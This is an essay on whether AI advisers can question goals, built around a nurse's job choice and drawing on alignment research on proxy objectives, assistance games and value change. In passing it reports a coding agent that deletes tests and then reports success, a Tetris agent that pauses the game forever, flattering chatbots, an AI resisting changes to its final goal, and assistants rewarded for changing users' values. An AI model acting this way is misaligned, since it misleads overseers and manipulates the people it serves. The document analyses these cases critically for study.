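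Elijah Millgram, a critic of specificationism, asks what makes one specification correct and another mistaken. If the nurse already wanted the higher salary, they could specify good parenting as paying for the best possible education and feel that the matter was settled. Making one's aims fit together is not a sufficient safeguard, since people can always do that by expecting less of themselves.

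Swartwood's method is a partial answer, because it lets the nurse check a specification against judgements about particular cases. If good parenting were mainly a matter of paying for things, a rich parent who never saw the children could be an excellent one, and the nurse doesn't believe that. But these judgements can also be wrong, and Swartwood accepts that any step in the process is open to challenge. Millgram has argued elsewhere that people learn what matters partly from experience, somewhat as they learn facts by induction. On that view, the nurse may have to be on call for a few weeks to find out whether the grandfather is a good enough substitute.

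A current language model can do much of this work, including proposing a definition, finding a counterexample and suggesting a revision. It is less clear whether a model can judge that the colleague is a good parent, or learn anything by trying out the job.

### Can an intelligent system question its own goal?

In *Architectural Wisdom*, the computer scientist Edward Chang (2026) argues that intelligence alone will never enable a machine to deliberate about final goals. Chang gives the example of a coding agent told to clean up a repository, the store of files for a software project. The agent deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. For Chang, intelligence is the ability to optimise for a given goal, while wisdom is the ability to question whether anyone should optimise for that goal at all. As long as the objective stays fixed,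 more intelligence only helps the agent pursue it more effectively.

Chang adds that language models have become dramatically more capable in three years, yet they still flatter users and use tools unsafely. This shows that greater capability has not been enough to fix these problems so far, but it doesn't show that intelligence and wisdom are separate. The coding agent is a doubtful example of the difference, because a more intelligent agent might well have realised that the user did not regard deleting the tests as cleaning up. It would then have specified the goal better without questioning whether the goal was worth pursuing. Chang concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

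Chang doesn't rule out machines that question goals, and he proposes adding a layer above the part that optimises. Before the system acts, this layer has to determine how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible. If the nurse asked the system to maximise income, the layer would have to consider the next ten years as well as the next payslip, the children as well as the nurse, and the fact that the children will be young only once. Tsai's argument doesn't account for a system like this, which has intelligence at its core but does something that intelligence alone might not. But the layer applies concerns that its designers chose and leaves any revision of values to people, so it could question the nurse's goal without ever deliberating about its own.

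A more general argument casts doubt on whether a machine could reconsider its own final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls it the finality argument and attributes it to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several AI researchers. In one version, which builds on Bostrom's point about protecting final goals, a rational agent judges every action by its current final goal and so would never choose to change it. For example, a system whose final goal was to maximise the nurse's income could predict that it would earn the nurse less money if it came to care about the children, so it would resist that change. In another version, only a higher goal could justify changing the final goal, and by definition there is no higher goal.

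Totschnig considers two obvious replies to the finality argument and thinks neither is decisive. One is that people do change their final goals, as when an activist gives up a political cause to devote themselves to their family. Defenders of the argument respond that evolution left humans with competing drives, so the activist never had a single final goal. The other reply is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal seems stupid. The physicist Max Tegmark suggests that more intelligent agents may be more inclined to change their goals, because they come to see the old ones as misguided or meaningless. Defenders answer that this projects human standards onto machines.

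Totschnig's own objection is that the argument treats an agent's beliefs and its final goals as entirely separate. He thinks a goal's meaning depends on how the agent understands the world. In a well-known scenario of Bostrom's, an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips turns the whole universe into them. The philosopher Steve Petersen asked whether these objects would still be paper clips once there was no paper left and nobody to clip it. An AI that decided they would not be might stop long before it had used up the universe.

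Totschnig argues that more precise wording would not prevent this, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If people today received an instruction about phlogiston, they would have to choose how to interpret it. They could take it literally, which would make it impossible to carry out, or work out what its writers would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

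This is a good objection, and it bears on specification. A system that settles what counts as a paper clip has reasoned about what its final goal consists in, although it still has the same goal in name. So even if the finality argument is sound, it rules out only replacing a final goal. The system could still deliberate about that goal in the sense that the grandmother does. Totschnig goes further and counts such reinterpretation as the system deciding for itself what its goal will be. That seems exaggerated, since there are limits to what anyone could sincerely take "paper clip" to mean.

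Totschnig also argues that a goal's validity depends on the agent's understanding of the world. A system with a general understanding of the world would understand goals too. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but a defender of finality could answer with Bostrom's point that a mind might see what is worth wanting and not act on it.

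Totschnig claims only that an AI could in principle choose its own final goals, not that anyone could build one that does. He also sees that this possibility has a drawback. If he is right, people need not fear that an AI will make paper clips for ever, but they also can't count on it to keep serving them. The nurse might reasonably prefer an adviser that was not free to give up the goal of helping.

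### What a machine might lack

The legal scholar Joshua Davis wrote in 2019 that there was no prospect of artificial wisdom. As Tsai reconstructs his reasoning, wisdom involves making moral judgements, which require a first-person perspective, and AI can't attain one.

Tsai objects that Davis never explains what "involves" means here. Moral judgement might be a necessary condition of wisdom or a part of it, and Davis assumes the connection without arguing for it. Tsai thinks wisdom is primarily about well-being and less directly related to morality than Davis supposes. This seems right, but Davis's argument can be adapted, because deciding how to live is at least as personal as deciding what is morally right. The nurse is asking "What shall I do?" rather than what parents in this position generally ought to do, and will have to live with the answer. If answering that question requires a first-person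 perspective, a machine needs one even if wisdom is primarily about well-being. Davis would still have to show that no machine could have such a perspective, and a chatbot's use of the word "I" does not settle whether it has one.

Hasselberger and Lott start from ordinary human competence. They imagine a man who makes excellent omelettes and keeps making them while his house burns down. He is good at the task but fails to see that he should stop. They contrast this kind of skill with what they call intelligent engagement in an activity, which means judging when, where, how and why to do it, given everything else that is going on. This includes whatever else the person is doing with their life, such as raising a child or learning the piano. Someone who decides to take their grandmother for a walk this afternoon usually understands, without explicit reasoning, how the walk fits into a long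 friendship with her.

Hasselberger and Lott's main examples of AI are game-playing systems. AlphaZero would go on playing brilliant Go while its own data centre burned. Another system, trained to play Tetris, learned to pause the game so that it could never lose. These examples are dated, because a present-day chatbot will certainly tell a cook to leave a burning kitchen. But Hasselberger and Lott also have an argument that doesn't depend on such failures. They distinguish between operating in accordance with a value and holding that value oneself. A car that beeps when a passenger is unbelted operates in accordance with the value of safety, but it doesn't value anyone's safety. They argue that people value things in relation to one another, as parts of a life they are leading, and that no AI system in anything like its 2023 form was leading a life. On this view, the chatbot's good advice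 about the fire doesn't show that it cares about the cook.

Their account only partly supports the sceptics. They argue that common sense already includes a grasp of what matters, and that wisdom is common sense to an uncommon degree. If so, human-level intelligence requires more than skill at finding means, and a machine that had it would be able to deliberate about ends. It also follows that engineers could not build a human-level intelligence with no values and add suitable ones later. Hasselberger and Lott take no position on whether anyone could build such a machine.

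### An adviser without ends of its own

These doubts are compatible with a weaker claim, that an adviser can help a person specify their ends without having ends of its own, or at least without being able to reconsider them. In the nurse's case, the machine would suggest what good parenting might consist in and look for cases that test each suggestion. The nurse would decide whether the colleague in the example is a good parent. The finality argument does not rule this out, because income would not be the machine's own goal. A machine with the fixed aim of helping the nurse live by the nurse's own values could change its view about income as often as the evidence required.

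Tsai borrows an example of what such help might be like from psychologists who study wisdom. They ask people what a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away should consider and do. People who call the idea crazy get a low score. Those who score high grant that marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea, but ask whether she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents, or lives in another culture, and also consider how to talk to her. Tsai says this illustrates a wise performance, not the mechanism behind it. The performance may still be most of what matters to someone who needs advice.

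Not everyone would call such a machine wise. Tsai (2023), in *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, quotes Nozick's view that someone who gives others good advice but lives foolishly is not wise. Whitcomb reaches the opposite verdict on the depressed man. Defenders of the weaker claim don't have to call the machine wise, since their claim is only about its advice.

Some of the other objections still apply to it. Hasselberger and Lott's objection is the most troublesome in practice, because choosing good test cases requires some sense of what is important. If the machine never brings up anyone like the colleague on rotating shifts, the nurse may settle for "dinner every evening" and turn down a job that would have suited the whole family. The nurse would have no way of noticing the omission. The machine also has only the nurse's own account to work from, and people often leave out what seems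 too obvious to mention.

Millgram's question about what makes a specification correct is as hard for a person working with an AI adviser as for a person alone, and it may be harder, because a fluent adviser can make almost any specification sound reasonable. Davis's objection has much less force while the nurse is judging the cases, because the nurse has the first-person perspective that the machine may lack. The objection regains its force if the nurse gets tired of judging cases and asks the machine what a good parent would do. This is one reason Tsai and his co-author Hsiu-lin Ku worry about how much people rely on AI.

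The finality argument still applies to the adviser's own aim. If its developers had made it aim to leave the nurse satisfied with the conversation, it would have no reason to question that aim. It might then help the nurse specify good parenting as whatever the nurse was already doing.

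## How does this differ from maximising a fixed utility function?

A system that aims only to leave the nurse satisfied with the conversation, or only to raise the nurse's income, is maximising a proxy for the nurse's values. A small numerical model makes it easier to see what goes wrong, and how much it helps to leave the machine unsure of those values.

Suppose the nurse has 100 units of effort to divide between earning pay (p) and being with the family (t), and that for this nurse the true value of any division is:

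V = √p + √t

The square roots give diminishing returns. The first unit of effort spent on pay adds 1 to the total, while the hundredth adds only about 0.05. The nurse adopts whatever division the system recommends.

### Maximising pay alone

The nurse starts with an even split, which is the best one possible. A system with √p as its fixed objective moves all the effort to pay. This raises √p from 7.07 to 10 but lowers the true value from 14.14 to 10.

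| Effort on pay / family | Value if only pay counts | Value if both count | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 10.61 |
| 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 | 11.18 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The system has no way of detecting the loss, because the only number it tracks has gone up.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world, each with a minimum level. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. They prove, under quite general conditions, that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

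The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the machine had not yet maximised it. For the pay maximiser, any time the nurse still spends with the family could be spent earning money.

How bad this gets depends on the omitted attribute's floor, the lowest value it can take. Family time cannot fall below zero in the nurse's model, so the true value never drops below 10. But neglect can do worse than reduce the hours to zero. It can end a marriage, for example, and a model that included this would have a lower floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor and pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad.

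A proxy can also work well for a while, so early success is weak evidence that an objective is safe to keep maximising. If the nurse had begun with 10 units on pay and 90 on the family, the true value would have been 12.65, and the pay maximiser would have improved it until the split was even. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of an online content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but give the system only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

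One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. It could look for better pay for the same hours, but could not affect the family's time. This works in the model, but a real machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always contains whatever matters most at the margin. With 10 units on pay and 90 on the family, an extra unit of pay is worth three times as much to the nurse as an extra unit of family time, so pay is a reasonable target for now. At an even split the two are worth the same, and the nurse should stop the machine. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the machine doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted attributes and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also know at each check what matters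 most, and the nurse may have wanted help with exactly that.

### Leaving the machine unsure of the objective

Designers can have a machine try to learn a person's utility function instead of giving it a fixed objective. Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to the nurse valuing only pay and to the nurse valuing both pay and family time. If it has to act without asking, it maximises the average of the two utility functions, √p + ½√t. The best division is then 80/20, with an expected value of 11.18. This division hedges between the two hypotheses and isn't the best under either one.

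If the assistant asks first, it can recommend 100/0 to a nurse who values only pay, for a value of 10, and 50/50 to a nurse who values both, for a value of 14.14. Asking therefore raises the average value from 11.18 to 12.07, a gain of 0.89. The assistant should ask when the time and trouble of answering would take away less than that gain. If it were already 90 per cent sure that the nurse valued family time, asking would add only 0.27.

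This is a very small assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters. The assistant has to act on what it has seen so far. Here the only hidden parameter is whether family time counts. Fern and colleagues described a version of the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described another in 2016, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of *AssistanceZero*, argued in 2019 that such games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

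Laidlaw and colleagues contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. That method can reward a response for looking helpful, and it gives the model little reason to ask questions. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

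Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant predicts the person's goal and next moves, and plans around them. With a simulated builder, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

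*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to assistants that work in ordinary language. The system keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the answers the user might give and estimates how much they would improve its performance. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, the same calculation that gave 0.89 for the nurse. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

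They also found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. That is reassuring for small requests, but a nurse who has resigned from the ward can't easily undo the mistake. General-purpose reasoning models also asked fewer clarifying questions as they reasoned more. However, language models played the users in these experiments, and real people may answer less clearly.

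People may also need help to see what a question is about. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot works out which features of a task its instructions left unclear, and explains this to the person before asking them to compare options. In a user study, it learned the true reward faster than a standard method. Similarly, an AI helping the nurse could point out that they had said nothing about evenings, then ask them to compare two rotas.

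Uncertainty about a person's values only protects the values that the designers included as possibilities. Neither of the functions the assistant is considering includes bedside care, so if the assistant could divide the 100 units between pay, family and bedside care, it would give bedside care nothing, whatever the nurse said about the family. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes therefore applies here too, and even the "true value" in this example would be dangerous to maximise. Guesses in ordinary language, like those of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can cover far more possibilities, but they can still leave out something the person values.

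All these experiments also had an answer to find. The Minecraft participants could see the finished house as a transparent overlay, and the simulated users had their intentions written out for them. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, loosen this assumption by studying a person who does not know their own reward function and learns it by trying things, while a robot sees only what they choose. They found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because it can be more useful to make choices that reveal what they have learned. But the reward function still exists from the start, and the person discovers it through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preference to change from one round to the next, though each round still has a definite preference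 to serve.

### When there is no answer yet

Suppose the assistant asks how much family time counts compared with pay, and the nurse, after thinking hard, honestly can't say. In the model, this means putting a weight on family time:

V = √p + w√t

If the nurse's values already determine w, the assistant can keep estimating it. But the nurse may not have settled the matter. In that case w has no true value yet, and if the assistant presses for one, the nurse will just make up a number.

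*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and yet they are not equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option, which should decide the choice if the two were equally good. Suppose the management post offers 80 units of pay and 20 of family time, and a part-time ward post offers 20 and 80. If w is 1, both are worth 13.42. Raising the management pay to 81 lifts that post to 13.47, so a nurse who thought the posts exactly equal should now choose it. If the nurse hears about the raise and is still torn, they did not think the posts equal, and no single value of w fits their response.

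Alternatively, the nurse may have a definite w and not know what it is. Someone in that position would also stay torn after a small raise, so the test can't rule this out. Wang reports that most philosophers who work on hard choices reject this explanation for the hardest cases, but a minority accept it. Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. He would apparently have stayed undecided even with a perfect forecast of what each choice would achieve. The disagreement matters because, if ignorance is all that makes choices hard, an assistance game with enough possibilities in it is the right model of advice, and the remaining problems are engineering ones.

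*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sides with the majority. Its example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, which the paper calls a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent this gap because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means a preference.

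They also object that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Two nurses might both turn down a management post, one because they have small children and the other because they dislike managing people. Their preferences look the same, but in ten years the first nurse might want the job. An adviser that had stored only their preferences could not predict or explain this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

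Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates each option by each value separately. A nurse considering a management post, for example, would ask how it would affect family, patients and finances. The person then commensurates these values, working out how to trade them off in the particular context, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide using whatever ranking they have. A utility function describes the person's preferences after all the trade-offs have been made, so a system that starts from a finished function can't help a nurse who is still working them out.

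A single scale is adequate for many choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention buying groceries and planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality. The nurse could let a maximiser pick the cheapest route to work. For larger matters, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that treats one career as best may steer people into it before they have formed a preference. For example, an assistant that gave even odds to w = 0.5 and w = 2 would average them and recommend 39 units on pay and 61 on the family. This recommendation would look as precise as any other and would not show that the nurse was undecided.

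Some decision theorists think gaps are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose the nurse is offered the management post with the raise. They swap it for the ward post, since neither is better, and then swap the ward post for the management post without the raise, for the same reason. They now have a worse version of their original offer. The nurse can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It seems a good one, since this rule only requires the nurse to remember past offers and still lets them have gaps.

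Wang suggests that a machine could detect a hard choice by using several utility functions with slightly different weights and reporting a preference only if they all ranked the same option first. With w = 0.5 the management post scores higher, by 11.18 to 8.94, and with w = 2 the ward post does, by 22.36 to 17.89. The machine would therefore report that the choice is hard, and a small raise wouldn't change this. Wang has not tested the idea. Someone would also have to decide which weights to include, and a nurse who has not settled on one weight may be just as unsure about the range.

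After a machine detects a hard choice, someone still has to resolve it. Wang observes that people often do so by deliberating until they form a preference, but doubts that present machines can do more than pick arbitrarily. Wang has in mind machines that must decide for themselves, such as self-driving cars, and for them this limitation matters a great deal. It matters less for an adviser, because the nurse it advises can resolve the choice.

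### Practices instead of quantities

A more radical view is that the things people care about most are not quantities at all. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people mostly take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, which have their own standards of doing well, rather than pursue final goals. A mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish tries to help it do so by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

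As a parent, for example, the nurse hopes their children will keep confiding in them. A system that maximised how often the children confided might suggest making them anxious about everyone else. The nurse would reject this without any calculation, because a good parent wouldn't do it. Grietzer calls the problem a "type mismatch" between human flourishing and the kind of objective an optimiser needs.

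One could reply that a better utility function would count the anxiety as a cost. Grietzer answers that quantities such as "overall philosophical excellence" make sense only to someone choosing what to do within the practice. Outside it, there are only arbitrary answers to questions such as whether admiring Aristotle commits us to filling the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy. This argument is persuasive about such totals but less so about choices like the nurse's, because someone who belongs to several practices has to divide their time between them, and no single practice has a standard for that. Grietzer argues that general virtues, such as kindness and honesty, keep practices in harmony, but two rotas might be equally kind and honest.

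### Is wisdom just intelligence with the right utility function?

A sceptic could accept all of this and say it only shows how easily people write down the wrong function, such as the pay maximiser's. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system would do everything a wise adviser would do if its function also included family time, bedside care, and the value of keeping options open and thinking things over, so wisdom is not a separate ability.

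Chang calls a closely related objection the "intelligence-completeness thesis". According to this thesis, a truly intelligent system would look far ahead, take account of the people it affected and avoid irreversible losses, because these things influence whether it achieves its goal. Chang gives four arguments against it.

One distinction is between pursuing a goal and questioning it, but the uncertain assistant already does some of the questioning. When told to maximise income, it treats the instruction as evidence about what the nurse values and may ask about the family before acting. Chang responds that such systems never assess whether the preferences they infer are wise. If the nurse's settled wish were to earn as much as possible and see the children once a year, the assistant would help to arrange it. That is a real difference, but not obviously a fault in an adviser meant to serve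 the nurse's own values.

Another argument relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is a good argument against the intelligence-completeness thesis, since an intelligent system whose goal is to make paper clips would take account of people who might switch it off but give their interests no weight. It does not work against the sceptic, who agrees that intelligence isn't enough and thinks the system also needs the right utility function.

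Chang also describes cases in which wisdom and intelligence seem to differ. A person with persistent back pain takes a painkiller, which stops the pain but hides the injury causing it. Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will overpower his judgement, so he binds himself beforehand, which protects him once he can no longer think clearly. The sceptic can reply that the painkiller serves the wrong objective, comfort instead of health, and that Odysseus's plan was a clever way of getting home alive.

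The sceptic can also accept Chang's remaining argument, that flattery and unsafe behaviour have persisted despite large gains in capability. We would expect this if developers had been training better and better optimisers on the wrong objectives. Chang's arguments therefore do little to weaken the sceptic's position.

### Describing anything as maximisation

The sceptic can also point out that anything the wise adviser does can be described as maximising a utility function. For example, the adviser's conversation with the nurse maximises a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of actions and 0 to every other sequence. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, the same description fits a system that does nothing. It also fits the pay maximiser, so it can't explain what the wise adviser does differently. Nobody could have used the function to build the adviser either, because nobody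 could write it down until the conversation was over.

A more substantial version of the point comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that if an agent's preferences over uncertain outcomes meet four conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is completeness, which means that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The nurse who is torn between the two posts does not meet this condition.

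Once the nurse chooses, an observer could assign the chosen post a higher number, but this would lose information about how the nurse chose. Wang gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the choice hard and picked at random, or formed a preference by thinking about it. The choice looks the same in each case, but an adviser would want to tell the cases apart, because someone who picked at random might welcome more help.

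Even Grietzer's alternative can be written as a utility function. Grietzer sketches a kind person as someone who maximises the sum of two terms, one for how kind the present action is and a smaller, more tightly limited one for how much kindness will follow. This concedes little, because the function describes a way of acting rather than a state of the world to bring about. It suggests that asking what a proposed adviser's utility function contains, who supplied it, and whether anything can change it is more useful than asking whether the adviser maximises one.

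The sceptic's position then depends on whether the right utility function exists before the nurse deliberates. If the nurse's values already determine how much family time counts, an uncertain assistant that considers a wide enough range of utility functions could in principle find out, and what people call wisdom would be skill at doing so. If the nurse settles that weight only by deliberating, the right function results from the adviser's help, so the adviser can't start with it.

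### Who judges the standard?

A sceptic could reply that the utility function can reward good deliberation instead of pay or family time, for instance by measuring how far the nurse would approve of the decision after informed and unhurried thought. The system would then not need to know in advance how much weight to give each. But somebody has to choose this standard, and it is open to the same doubts as any other objective. For example, it might ignore how much time a parent of small children has for unhurried thought.

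Any layer that judges objectives has this difficulty, including Chang's, which checks time horizon, people affected and irreversible loss. If those three checks are fixed, the system still has a fixed standard, just one level higher. Chang does not claim they are sufficient, and would add a fourth if a new case called for it. But to recognise such a case, someone has to judge the checks by a further standard. A second layer built to do this would need a third to judge it, and so on.

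Chang stops the regress by leaving revisions to people acting through legitimate procedures. This is sensible, but legitimacy needs a standard too. Chang's test requires proper authorisation, genuine accountability and no sign that some interest has captured the institution, and Chang accepts that it won't settle every case. For example, a hospital that runs the nurse's adviser and is short of managers might follow the rules at every step and still approve a revision that gives more weight to career progress.

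The regress would do less harm if the layer did not maximise its standard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns systems that maximise a proxy, and a layer that only raises a question when something looks wrong does not do this. Chang keeps the layer's measures separate partly for this reason, since a single score would let a system make up for failing on one measure by doing better on another. But if the system underneath is still maximising pay, it will sacrifice whatever the checks do not cover, which could well be bedside care.

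It also helps that people do not have to justify every standard before using it. The nurse relied on an unproven judgement about a colleague to reject the idea that a good parent is at home every evening. Another time, a principle might lead them to change their mind about the colleague. People can question any judgement, but never all of them at once, so they do not need a highest standard to justify the rest. An adviser could work the same way, testing its questions and checks against the nurse's judgements, and those judgements against each other. Judgements that fit together can still be mistaken. For example, a nurse who grew up in a family that admired earning above everything might take the management post and later regret it.

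## Whose values count when a person's values change?

The nurse might also take the management post and never regret it, because the job changes what they care about. People tend to take on values that fit their jobs. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from a council's conservation team. Conservation would suit her current values, while police work would frustrate her because it leaves little room for self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. An adviser could know all this and still not know which job to recommend.

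Conversation can change values more directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its mortality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that short talks with a chatbot prompted to shift people's moral judgements did so, and that the change was still there two weeks later. So the questions that help the nurse work out what good parenting is may also change how much the nurse cares about it. The usual assistance game leaves this out because it assumes the person's utility function stays the same whatever the assistant does.

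### A ten-round example

Suppose an assistant serves someone for ten rounds and can supply either A or B in each. The person values A at 1 and B at 0. In round one, the assistant can instead supply nothing and change the person's values, so that they value A at 0 and B at 2.

| | Scored by the values held in each round | Scored by the original values | Scored by the changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
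| Influence the person, then supply B | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 0 = 0 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Leave the person alone and supply A | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

An assistant that maximises the first score will change the person, and one that maximises the second will not. Both predict the person's reactions perfectly, so more knowledge would not settle the disagreement. The numbers also don't show whether the change is good, because A could be reading and B gambling, or the other way round.

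The incentive to influence someone also depends on how long the relationship lasts. If each round is judged by the values the person holds at the time, influencing them scores 2(n − 1) over n rounds, and leaving them alone scores n. Influence therefore scores lower over one round, the same over two, and higher over three or more. An assistant that serves someone for years may thus have an incentive to change them that a system answering one question lacks.

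### Scoring by past, present or future values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of such cases. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system's actions change the state of the world and a reward function scores the results. They then add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ:

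Change: the next state and the next θ depend on the present state, the present θ and the action

Reward: R_θ(state, action, next state)

An action can therefore affect both what happens and the standard by which the person judges it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The ten-round example is ambiguous in this sense, and so is their example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if exposure turned him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his values at the time, and each later one scores +100. A system that scores each moment by the values Bob has at that moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

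The mathematics may not be enough to determine whose values should count. Most people would say Bob's original values, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. They compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The table applies each to the ten-round example, assuming that the person's values would have stayed the same without the assistant.

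| What the system maximises | Choice in the ten-round example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by the values held at each moment | Influence | Often makes it worthwhile to change people |
| Reward by the final values | Influence | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Reward by the initial values | Leave alone | Can lock in values the person would have outgrown |
| Reward by the values the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
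| Reward at each moment, without altering how values develop | Leave alone | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Immediate reward only | Leave alone | Still permits influence that pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Reward by one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of values | Leave alone | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

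Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to scoring each moment by the values the user holds at that moment. Training a chatbot on human feedback is closer to scoring by the values people end up with, because they judge a response after it has affected them. This training can therefore reward the chatbot for flattering or persuading them.

Relying on a person's initial values does not even reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximised reward as judged by his initial values would urge him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, however miserable he was.

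The last definition in the table, proposed by Carroll and colleagues, is the safest. But in the ten-round example, every round without A counts as a loss under the original values, so the system may only supply A. Teaching and therapy are valuable largely because they change people, and a rule this strict could forbid much of both.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. They can build systems that help only when nobody's past, present or possible future self would object, but such systems will often do nothing. Or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The examples are very small, and they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. The problem arises even though the systems in these examples know everything about the person's possible values, so better methods of learning what people want would not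 remove it.

### Why later approval is not enough

One possible test is to wait and ask the nurse afterwards. Economists and lawyers have discussed a similar test for nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Sunstein (2017) writes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that many nudges aim to make people better off by their own judgement, but that this criterion is partly ambiguous. It is clearest when people already have definite preferences and the nudge helps satisfy them.

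Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a demanding version of the test, in which the person judges the nudge with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational biases. He discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. Suppose someone would rather remain childless, but the government nudges them into adopting. They bond with the child and are sincerely glad they adopted. The nudge passes the test, although it steered them towards an end they did not have. More reflection would not change the parent's judgement, because nothing is wrong with their reasoning.

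The ten-round example shows why this happens. The person will approve whether the assistant changes them or leaves them alone, so their approval gives the assistant no reason to prefer either choice. Similarly, the nurse might be content in whichever job the adviser recommended, whether management or ward nursing. Disapproval is more informative, because if the nurse regretted moving to management even after an adviser had encouraged them to value it, that would be good evidence that the advice was bad.

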